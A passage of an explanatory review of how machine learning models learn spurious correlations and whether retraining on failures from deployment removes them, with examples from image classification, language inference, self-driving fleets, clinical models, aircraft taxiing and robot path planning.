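# Correcting deployed machine learning models with failure data when they have learned spurious correlations

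## What is a spurious correlation, and why does it come to light after deployment?

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the right answer that holds in a model's training data but not reliably where people use the model. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a model that classifies animal pictures can do well by checking for grass, but then fail on a cow on a beach. Such faults occur in image recognition, medical diagnosis and text processing. Models that have them often pass the tests developers run before release, and the faults then show up as failures in use. The usual remedy is to collect those failures, label them with the right answers and train the model on them. Whether this removes the fault depends a good deal on how the model came to rely on the spurious feature.

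In statistics, "spurious" has a different meaning. It describes any correlation without a causal link, whether it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, yet a model could use it to predict tides reasonably well. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), the source of this example, analysed 65 papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it carried over to new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it did harm. For a deployed model, the main worry is whether it carries over. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues,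 2019) accordingly defines a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

The same fault has several other names, some of which Delzer and Bender (2026) list in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. One is the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

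### How training rewards a cue

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one, developers gather examples and label each with its right answer. They also choose a loss function, a formula that gives a high number when the model's output is far from the label and a low number when it is close. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) in many small steps, so as to bring down the average loss over all the examples:

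$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ the loss function and $n$ the number of examples. Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimisation.

The formula has no term for why a feature predicts the label. A core feature, such as the animal's shape, is relevant to the right answer wherever people use the model. A cue is a feature that carries a spurious correlation, such as the photograph's background. Both can lower the average loss. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on the cue. It may even improve results on ordinary test data, as it does in the numerical experiments of *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025). For example, a blue background helps with predicting boats as long as the boats in the test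 data tend to have one, even though the background does not make something a boat.

A model may not use every cue that correlates with the label in its training data. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the data that crowd workers wrote for this task, words like "never" correlate strongly with contradiction (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*). In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 61.6% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so many of the labels can be predicted from that sentence's wording. The same type of model got 89.4% with both sentences, but these scores don't show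 how far it relied on that wording, since it may have found better evidence in the pair. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes in its definitions that a trained model may exploit only some of the attributes that correlate with the label.

### Cows and camels

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the problem with a thought experiment about cows and camels, to which this example adds numbers. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 9,500 of them, the animal has its usual background, grass for a cow and sand for a camel. In the other 500, the backgrounds are swapped.

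| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 4,750 | 250 |
| Camel | 250 | 4,750 |

The 9,500 photographs in which the cue points to the right answer are aligned examples, and the 500 in which it points to a wrong answer are counterexamples.

The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets every aligned example right and every counterexample wrong, so it scores 95% on these photographs and on any test set with the same mix. Suppose instead that the background is independent of the animal, with cows and camels still equally common. If a share $p$ of the photographs shows grass, the rule is right on $p$ of the cows and $1-p$ of the camels, so its accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = 50\%$ for any $p$, no better than chance. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes over-reliance on shortcuts in the same terms and proves that, in one small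 network, the spurious cue comes to dominate when the correlation is as strong as possible.

Training that works as designed can still produce a model that follows the background rather than the shape. Suppose the model can read shape correctly only 94% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. When it is shown a cow on sand and reads the shape correctly, the shape favours "cow" by 94 to 6, or about 16 to 1, but the sand favours "camel" by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If the two kinds of error are independent, the combined odds slightly favour "camel", so "camel" is the answer that minimises average error on this mix of photographs. If the model read shape correctly 97% of the time, it would answer "cow", but at odds of less than 2 to 1, where the shape alone would have given 32 to 1.

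*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expresses the general case as a product of three factors: one for the core features, one for the input's other attributes and one for how common each class is. A spurious correlation distorts the attribute factor, which raises the model's confidence in the class that usually occurs with the spurious attribute.

Average accuracy hides this. Researchers therefore sort the examples into groups by class and cue, here the four cells of the table, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For the grass rule it is 0%. Real networks usually fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues built a test version of the cow problem, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land, and the background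 matches the bird in 95% of them overall, according to *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026). A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar worst-group accuracy of 57.3% before any correction.

### Why the fault passes the tests

Developers normally shuffle their data and set part of it aside, some for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and some for a final test. The parts then contain the same cues in the same proportions. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling "is something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and that it destroys the information about which correlations vary between data sources. Delzer and Bender similarly argue that validation and test splits used in model selection often share the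 training data's spurious correlation, so accuracy stays high until the model runs in an environment where the cue has changed or vanished.

The grass rule's accuracy always equals the share of aligned examples, so it falls to 60% on a coast where 40% of the photographs are counterexamples. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of cameras that photograph wild animals automatically, describes real recognition systems that correctly identified cows on alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches.

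*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with real chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. The team used 433 images, 218 with an enlarged heart and 215 normal. The X-ray beam enters at the front of the chest in an AP view and at the back in a PA view. In the training and validation data, every enlarged heart came from an AP image and every normal one from a PA image. The team took a network already trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on these X-rays. The network classified all 275 training images and 97.9% of the 48 validation images correctly. Its accuracy averaged 98.2% on 57 test images with the same pairing, but was 39.6% on 53 test images with the pairing reversed.

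The researchers created the perfect association by selecting images, without changing any pixels or labels. They do not claim that view and disease go together this way in PadChest as a whole, and they offer the result as an illustration, separate from their main experiments. The demonstration is also small, with only 53 reversed images. A model that relied on the view alone would have got all 53 wrong, but this one got 21 right, so it had probably learned something besides the view. The demonstration still shows that validation accuracy can look excellent while the model fails on most of the cases that break the association.

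Such cues also arise without an experimenter introducing them. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study of pneumonia detection across three American hospitals, in which the model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the X-ray. Both the token's position and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals.

### Other causes of failure, and when more data helps

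Failures in the field look much the same whatever caused them, because each consists of an input and a wrong answer. Spurious correlations are only one possible cause. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which sorts image classifiers' mistakes by type, attributes to them up to 15% of the errors that state-of-the-art models made on man-made objects. This figure covers only cases where a model names an absent object that often accompanies something in the picture, such as skis when the picture shows a ski mask and the Alps.

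Sometimes a model makes mistakes because it has seen too little data of some kind. If the training set had only a dozen photographs of calves, mistakes on calves would be unsurprising, and more photographs of calves would fix them. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) presents a way to estimate how much more data would help. It models the error on a group as $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$, where $n$ is the number of training examples from that group. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, but developers need a different model or additional measurements to reduce $\delta$, because more examples of the same sort don't change it.

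Adding more photographs in the same proportions does little to correct a shortcut. If the developer doubles the collection to 20,000, with 19,000 aligned examples and 1,000 counterexamples, the grass rule still scores 95%. The extra data would help only indirectly, by improving the model's reading of shape until shape became a more reliable cue than the background. If the developer instead added 9,000 counterexamples to the original 10,000 photographs, split evenly between cows on sand and camels on grass, background and animal would be independent and the rule would score 50% on the training data. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) contrasts errors from sparse data with errors from a spurious correlation, where the model can be highly confident and wrong, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to the examples it needs.

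Wrong labels also cause failures, and developers can fix these by correcting the labels. In the cow and camel set, however, the labels are already correct. Zhang and colleagues compared spurious correlations with wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They first added a faint patch to the training pictures of cars and left the labels correct. After 20 or more passes through the data, accuracy on cars without the patch averaged 58% to 62%, about 30 percentage points below its earlier level, though results varied widely between runs. When they instead flipped the labels of cars at random with a probability of one half, accuracy stayed between 92% and 94%, because random errors do not form a consistent false rule. Wrong labels can still do great harm when they follow a pattern. When the flips depended on the model's own predictions, average accuracy fell to between 23%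 and 50%.

The world may also have changed since the developers collected their data, so that the correct answer for the same input is now different. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) gives a medical example: respiratory failure became less closely associated with hospitalisation for COVID-19 after the Omicron variant arrived. New data may be enough to repair such a model, but sometimes developers must fix the data pipeline or replace features that are no longer informative. Old examples can mislead the model here because they record a relationship that no longer holds. The old cow photographs, by contrast, are still labelled correctly and are misleading only because too many of them show cows on grass.

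A developer needs to know the cause of a drop in performance before collecting more data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) starts from the premise that different shifts require different solutions, and offers a method for attributing parts of the drop to each shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. The students differed from the patients in age, diet, hormone levels and many other ways, and sampling more students would not have removed those differences.

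Adding data from a new source can even make a model worse. *When More is Less* (2023) covers combinations of four chest X-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels. In 43% of the settings, a model trained on two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both than a model trained on one, because combining the data can itself introduce a spurious correlation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) therefore recommends looking for more informative environments "rather than simply more samples". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues, from earlier literature rather than new experiments, that neither scale nor naive fine-tuning easily resolves the problem, and that more diverse data may not be enough either.

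In practice the causes overlap. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as a case of spurious correlation, rare attributes and unequal classes. With only 56 water birds on land, it gives a network both a misleading background and very few counterexamples to learn from. Still, failure data (cases that a deployed model got wrong, now labelled with the right answer) should help more than a fresh random sample. The grass rule is wrong only on counterexamples, so every failure is a photograph of the kind that the training set lacked.

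## How do failures in the field become training data?

A failure becomes a training example only after someone has noticed it and worked out what the model should have done. Developers usually work in a cycle. They find a failure, classify the fault, label the case correctly and look for similar cases. They then add all of these cases to the training set, retrain the model, test it and release it, and repeat the process with the new version's failures. Developers of self-driving cars call this cycle a "data engine" or "data flywheel". They have automated much of it because their cars record far more driving than people could review.

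### Fleets of self-driving cars

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to report a mistake. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI model, the "Critic", that searches the millions of miles the company's cars drive each week for undesirable behaviour, such as breaking a traffic law or braking uncomfortably. Riders and local communities also send feedback.

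How a failure becomes training data depends on the kind of mistake. At Motional, another developer, staff send a scene to human annotators if the car detected something wrongly. If the car detected a pedestrian but predicted the wrong movement, software can label the scene automatically, since the rest of the recording shows where the pedestrian went. When the car's own driving was at fault, the recording doesn't show what the car should have done. Waymo generates an improved alternative behaviour for these events and uses it as training data, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

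Training on even a few dozen failures will seldom change a model much. If one field photograph in twenty is a counterexample, a developer would have to review 180,000 photographs to find the 9,000 counterexamples needed to balance the cow and camel set. Developers therefore search for more cases like the ones the model got wrong.

A Tesla patent, *SYSTEM AND METHOD FOR OBTAINING TRAINING DATA* (Karpathy, 2025), explains how a fleet of cars can do the searching. Its main example is a driving network that has difficulty recognising tunnel exits:

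1. Staff put together a small set of images with and without tunnel exits. A hundred or a thousand examples may be enough.
2. They run the images through the existing network and take the output of one of its internal layers, such as the second to last. On that output they train a small "trigger classifier" to recognise tunnel exits.
3. They send the trigger classifier to the cars wirelessly. It runs beside the driving network and scores what the cameras record.
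4. A car keeps the images that score above a threshold, perhaps at most one every 30 minutes. It uploads them with details such as location, time of day, speed and steering angle.
5. Staff review and annotate the images, add them to the original training set, train a new network and send it to the cars.

The trigger classifier needs little computing power because the driving network has already done most of the processing. Tesla can deploy one without changing the driving software. The patent gives the example of a classifier for cobblestone roads that starts gathering images within minutes. Tesla can also add conditions for keeping an image, such as a recent disengagement of an automated driving feature, which may mean something went wrong.

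Karpathy filed the patent application in 2019. It describes an invention and isn't evidence of how the company works day to day. Its statement that the new network recognises tunnel exits better is a claim about the design, not a test result. The method also requires staff to know what they are looking for. If the network's real problem were sudden brightness, a search for tunnel exits would find only some of the relevant cases. The trigger classifier works from the driving network's internal features, so it can only pick out things that those features distinguish.

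Before release, Motional checks in simulation that the retrained model does better on cases specific to the problem, such as handling pedestrians, and on its whole dataset. Checking the whole dataset guards against a fix that causes new mistakes elsewhere. Waymo tests the improved driving in its simulator, uses the Critic to verify the fix, and releases the new version only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

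Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But its driving model, simulator and critic all derive from the same underlying model, so they could share a blind spot. The critic might then not flag a mistake, and the simulator might not reproduce the conditions that cause it. A separate layer in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, but a path can pass both checks and still be a poor choice. Neither of Waymo's posts reports how often a retrained model stopped making the mistake that prompted the retraining.

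### Imitation learning

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars' own driving now far exceeds those recordings. The company argues that nothing can replace this experience. Imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying an expert, has an older and more precise version of this argument.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a weakness of plain copying. Suppose a learner makes a mistake in a share $\epsilon$ of the situations that the expert encounters, and a run lasts $T$ steps. Each action affects what comes next, so a single mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it has no training. The chance of at least one mistake during the run is at most $T\epsilon$, and in the worst case everything after that mistake goes wrong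 too, which costs up to $T$ steps:

$$\text{expected mistakes} \;\le\; T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a 100-step run could contain up to 10 mistakes on average if mistakes lead to further mistakes, compared with 0.1 if they do not.

Their remedy is an algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstration. Then the learner acts, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The researchers add these labelled situations to the earlier data, retrain the learner on the whole collection and repeat the process. Finally, they keep the version that does best in validation.

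The number of extra mistakes then grows in proportion to $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. The factor $u$ is the largest number of extra mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and mistakes grow in proportion to the length of the run rather than its square.

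Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. The learner steered from a small, coarse version of the screen image, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With plain copying, more laps from the human expert made no difference, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15. With an earlier iterative method, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

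They found much the same in a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that copied it had no example of what to do when standing right against one, and often got stuck there. With DAgger, the learner also reached those positions, but the expert then supplied the right action for them, and the learner eventually learned to get free.

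This is good evidence that a learner needs labels for the situations it gets itself into, at least in two games. But DAgger differs from training on a failure log because the expert labels every situation the learner reached, including those it handled well, so the new data has the same mix of cases that the learner meets. It also requires an expert who can label thousands of situations on request. And it was designed for situations missing from the training data, not for misleading cues. If a cue goes with the right action in 95% of the situations the learner reaches, the data DAgger collects will contain the same correlation.

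### Clinical models

A hospital may have to wait a long time to learn whether a prediction was correct. If a model predicts whether a patient will survive for 30 days, nobody can check the prediction until then. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) suggest also tracking how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as 5-day survival, as an early warning. Some outcomes depend on judgement, which the model's predictions might influence. For one update of a model that predicts delirium in intensive care, staff therefore had to assess patients without knowing the predictions. A correct prediction can also look wrong if doctors acted on the model's warning and prevented the event.

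Feng and colleagues distinguish reactive updating, in which a hospital updates a model only after monitoring has detected a problem, from continual updating, in which it updates the model regularly whether or not there is a known problem. In 2022, updates in practice were mostly one-off and reactive.

Reactive updating typically relies on control charts, which hospitals borrowed from manufacturing. A chart tracks a statistic such as prediction error and raises an alarm when the statistic leaves its normal range. In a simulation of a model that forecasts blood pressure, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed at the 30th patient, and the chart raised an alarm at the 35th. Staff would then look for the cause and decide whether to update the model.

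Such a chart is good at detecting changes in the error rate, but a shortcut that the model learned in its original training may not cause one. The chart raises an alarm only if counterexamples to the shortcut become more common. If one patient in twenty is a counterexample both when the hospital sets the chart's normal range and afterwards, the error rate stays constant and within that range.

Continual updating doesn't need an alarm, but it has other risks. A model that trains only on recent data can lose what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting), while one that trains on everything ever collected may adapt too slowly. Guarantees for updating methods, when they exist, often cover only average performance over a long period, so the model may still get worse for some group of patients.

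The size of the update also matters. The smallest kind, recalibration, converts each of the model's scores into a new one, for example by lowering every predicted risk. Recalibration cannot remove a shortcut, because two patients with the same old score will get the same new score, whichever features produced the old one. Larger updates use other variables or refit the top layer of a network, and the largest retrain the whole model. Feng and colleagues note that larger updates can handle more complex changes but are more sensitive to noise, and that simple ones often work well in medicine, where new data arrive slowly.

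Regulation also affects what a developer can change. When Feng and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required developers to leave an algorithm unchanged after approval. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer agree on future changes with the agency in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended modifications, sets out the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

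This suits routine retraining on new data. But Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarise the guidance, point out that it covers only specified changes and that some modifications still require a new submission. If a manufacturer discovers an unexpected shortcut, the plan may not cover the repair, particularly if the model needs a new input or a different design. The FDA is also considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how manufacturers should monitor them after release. Its August 2026 discussion paper on this sets no requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

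### What the failure log leaves out

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has published a rare example of a real error log. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates which hospital patients need palliative care. The model uses 126 features and runs about 80,000 times a day. A team member checks it every Monday and Thursday, usually for 5 to 10 minutes.

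The team gathered the log's 14 entries from emails between data scientists and IT staff. Most of them concern servers, databases and data feeds. One problem affected the model's inputs. Blood tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, seemed to become gradually rarer because the clinic had adopted a new laboratory code that was not in the model's training data. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old feature, which required no failure data.

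None of the entries records a patient whose need the model misjudged. The team had no correct answers to check the predictions against, so it compared the distribution of predicted probabilities from the last two weeks with that from the training data. This comparison can detect changed inputs or a broken part of the system. It would not detect a model that misjudged the same kind of patient at a steady rate, because the distribution would stay the same.

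Many failures are never logged. Those that are logged are unlikely to be a representative sample, because someone had to complain, a monitoring program had to flag the case, or an outcome had to contradict the prediction. Chat assistants have a similar problem, because only some users rate the answers.

Even a complete log of failures would omit most of the cases in which a model used a shortcut. Suppose the classifier that relies on grass and sand processes 1,000 new photographs, and the background is misleading in 50 of them. It gets those 50 wrong and the other 950 right. A classifier that identified animals perfectly by shape would give the same answers on the 950, so they appear to show that the model works, even though it based them all on the background. Adding all 1,000 photographs to the original 10,000 would leave the share of counterexamples in the training set at 5%. Adding only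 the 50 failures would raise it to about 5.5%, and the grass rule would still get about 94.5% of the training set right.

The log also seldom shows which feature caused the error. If the model mistook a cow on a beach for a camel, the cause could be the sand, the strong light or the distance to the animal. Details such as time and location, which Tesla's cars upload, describe the circumstances of a failure but don't identify the feature that caused it.

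Comparing failures with successes may not help at first either. If the 50 failures are 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass, half of them show sand. But half of the 950 successes also show sand, nearly all of them ordinary pictures of camels in the desert, so sand alone appears unrelated to the errors. The developer sees the pattern only after separating the animals and finding that the model got every cow on sand wrong and every cow on grass right. In a real collection, the developer may not have recorded the background. Even if sand stands out, it tends to appear with bright light and open ground, so the developer may not be able to tell which of these misled the model.

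## Does retraining on failures remove the fault?

Retraining on failures usually makes a model more accurate on similar cases. In several experiments, however, the model made more mistakes on ordinary cases, and sometimes it had probably learned a new shortcut. The clearest successes came when developers could obtain correct answers cheaply and had training data for the whole range of conditions in which the model was used.

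### Fine-tuning on a few hard cases

A failure log seldom shows why a model went wrong, but the model's response to a little further training can provide a clue. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, tried this on language models. They took a trained model and a "challenge" dataset, a collection of cases that other researchers had designed to be hard for such models. They fine-tuned the model on a small part of the challenge data and stopped once its accuracy on ordinary validation data had not improved for five passes. Then they tested it on ordinary data and on challenge cases they had held back. They distinguish three outcomes:

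- The gap between the two scores closes and ordinary accuracy holds up. The model was capable of handling the hard cases, but its original training data had too little variety.
- The gap stays. The model cannot adapt to these cases even after some exposure to them, so the weakness probably lies in the model itself.
- Ordinary accuracy falls, whether or not the challenge score improves. The hard cases conflict with the original data in some way. For example, they may have a different mix of labels, or contain a cue that the original data lack.

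The main tests used two models for natural language inference. One challenge dataset added the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. This doesn't change the right answer, but the word "not" tends to push such models towards "contradiction". Another added "and true is true", to exploit the models' sensitivity to word overlap between the two sentences. The gap between ordinary accuracy and challenge accuracy closed quickly on both datasets. One of the models needed only 100 challenge examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, to close over 90% of the gap, and its ordinary accuracy stayed high.

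That result is encouraging, but the test cases contained the same added phrase as the fine-tuning examples. A model could do well on them by learning to ignore "and false is not true" while still treating "never" as a sign of contradiction everywhere else.

The gap remained when the challenge was misspelled words. A version of one model that also read words letter by letter did no better, so the weakness went beyond how the model represented single words. The gap also remained when the first sentence was much longer than usual, though one model's gap was only 2.5% to begin with.

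On a dataset about numerical reasoning, retraining closed the gap but made both models substantially worse on ordinary sentence pairs. One model needed 100 examples to close it and the other needed 750. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples. In 35% of the dataset's examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three simple rules of this sort correctly labeled over 80% of the dataset, so the models had probably learned such rules rather than how to reason about numbers.

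Something similar happened in question answering, where each challenge passage ended with an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about a quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII, the extra sentence described a made-up quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap for one model, but its score on ordinary passages fell by 7%. The misleading sentence always came last, so the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence, which in an ordinary passage may contain the answer.

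The method also has trouble when most of the hard cases share a label, because the model can then do well on them by always predicting that label. Real failure logs could easily have this problem. If a log contained only cows on sand, a model could fit it by answering "cow" more often.

### A later test with tables

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, repeated the procedure with RoBERTa, a more capable language model. Their model read a table from Wikipedia and decided whether a sentence about it was true, false or impossible to judge from the table. It got 74.9% right on the standard test set. To see what it relied on, the team deleted the table rows that contained the evidence. The correct answer then became "impossible to judge", but the model still answered "true" or "false" in more than three quarters of the cases where it had first given one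 of those answers. A model that saw only the sentences got 60.5% right, so it could guess many of the answers from their wording alone.

The team then made two kinds of hard case. For the first, they edited the sentence so that the right answer flipped, for example by changing an album's length from 46 to 56 minutes. For the second, they edited the table. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on up to 300 examples of each kind. The results table below shows accuracy on the standard test set and on hard cases made from it.

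| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Before | After 100 examples | After 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited sentences | Standard test | 74.9% | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| Edited sentences | Flipped answers | 51.5% | 57.9% | 57.5% |
| Edited tables | Standard test | 74.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| Edited tables | Flipped answers | 44.0% | 50.4% | 52.1% |

Gupta and colleagues class both results as improvement that lowered ordinary accuracy. The improvement was also small. The right answer in every flipped case was either "true" or "false", so guessing between them would score about 50%. Much of what the model learned also seems to have been specific to tables in its original training set. On edited sentences about those tables, its accuracy on flipped answers rose from 53.9% to 79.3% after 100 examples, while on new tables it rose by only about 6 percentage points.

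Part of the damage may have come from the mix of labels, because the edited cases never had "impossible to judge" as the right answer. After fine-tuning on edited sentences, accuracy on a sample of ordinary cases whose answer was "true" or "false" fell by less than one percentage point, so most of the 7-point loss was probably on cases that were impossible to judge. The mix of labels doesn't explain the loss in the experiment with edited tables, where accuracy on "true" and "false" cases also fell by about 6 points.

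### An aircraft that follows the runway

In a simulator, developers can produce failures on demand and check what caused them. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. In the main test, the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

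The team simulated about 4,000 runs with different starting positions, times of day, clouds and rain. The aircraft met the requirement in 55% of them and left the runway in 9.1%. When they reran failed cases with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft always met the requirement, so the network's estimates caused those failures.

The failures were concentrated in the early morning, on clear afternoons, and about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it. The afternoon failures were puzzling because the pictures were bright and clear. However, the aircraft's own shadow came into view shortly after noon and moved across the picture during the afternoon. When the researchers repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared. A developer with only a log of real drives or flights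 could not have run this test.

To repair the network, the team generated a completely new training set, the same size as the old one, with pictures from the whole range of conditions. The retrained network met the requirement in 82% of runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 3.9%. The team also trained a version on conditions chosen with a Halton sequence, which spreads samples more evenly than random draws do. That version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. Its performance no longer depended on the time of day under any type of cloud, so the fault with the shadow seems to have gone, at least in the simulator.

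The failures at the crossing remained. Neither the centreline nor the edge markings are clearly visible there, so pictures taken there contain less of the information the network needs. The team generated another training set with more pictures from around the crossing and from the start of the runway, where the network also had difficulty. The aircraft then met the requirement in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. At the crossing it still typically strayed by several metres, and on the rest of the runway it did worse than after the earlier retraining. The size of the training set was fixed, so including more pictures of these two areas meant including fewer of the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues suggest that further improvement might need a larger set.

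The usual remedy of adding failures to the existing training data did no better than generating a larger training set from scratch. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the variety of the new data, and that the failures were useful mainly for showing which conditions to include.

It is unclear whether the shadow was a spurious cue or something the network had rarely seen, because Boeing deliberately did not tell the researchers which pictures it had used for training. If most of those pictures had no shadow, the failures would come from a gap in the training data. Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which the team considered clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

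### A robot arm that learns from its own failures

A model can also be retrained repeatedly on its own failures without any human labelling. Ionescu (2021), in *Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Safe, Real-Time Robot Path Planning*, did this with a robot arm that has to move around obstacles such as a worker's hand. A small neural network plans a curved path over the obstacle:

$$\left|\frac{x}{a}\right|^n + \left|\frac{y}{b}\right|^n = 1$$

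The width $a$ depends on where the movement starts and ends. The network predicts the height $b$ and the exponent $n$, which controls how square the curve is. A point is safely inside the curve if the left side of the equation is less than 1, so the robot can check each prediction almost instantly by plugging in the coordinates of the obstacle's corners. If a corner is outside the curve, the robot rejects the prediction and uses a slower but reliable algorithm. The system also records the failed case, and another algorithm that is too slow to use during movement computes the best curve for it.

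Ionescu trained the first version on 10,000 examples and tested it in simulation. Each test cycle had 60 movements with 100 predictions each, or 6,000 predictions. After each cycle he added the failed cases to the original 10,000 examples, removed near-duplicates and retrained the network. When the arm avoided the obstacle by moving vertically, the first version failed in 8.31% of predictions (about 500) and the sixth in 0.46% (about 28).

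The second and third versions, however, failed only slightly less often than the first and made mistakes on some cases that it had handled correctly. The fourth relearned those cases, and only the fifth was clearly better than the first. When the arm avoided the obstacle horizontally, the fifth version had the lowest failure rate, 2.69%, and another round of retraining brought no further gain. Ionescu recommends keeping the previous version as a backup in case a new one does worse.

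This is the best result for retraining on failures among these experiments, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The robot detected every failed prediction, and an algorithm supplied the right answer for each one. The failures also had a simple cause that involved no misleading cue. Most occurred when the obstacle was near the edge of the area covered by the training data, because the network had no examples from beyond the edge. The later versions faced new random movements in the same general arrangement, and Ionescu expects the failure rate to rise again if the arrangement changes.

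### Adding failures or deleting bad examples

If some of the training data caused the failures, a developer could remove those data instead of adding more. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, developed a way to do this. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on the failures, with a penalty for moving its parameters far from their old values. They then give each training example $z$ a score:

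$$r(z) = \log p(z \mid \hat{\theta}) - \log p(z \mid \hat{\theta}_{+F})$$

The first term measures how well the original model fits the example, and the second measures how well the copy fits it. A positive score means that learning the failures worsened the model's fit to the example, so the example conflicts with the failures. The developer deletes the examples with the highest scores and adapts the original model to the remaining data.

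The researchers tested this on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They introduced faults by swapping some labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cats and dogs. They repaired each model using half of its mistakes on the test set, then used the other half to check whether the repair worked on new failures.

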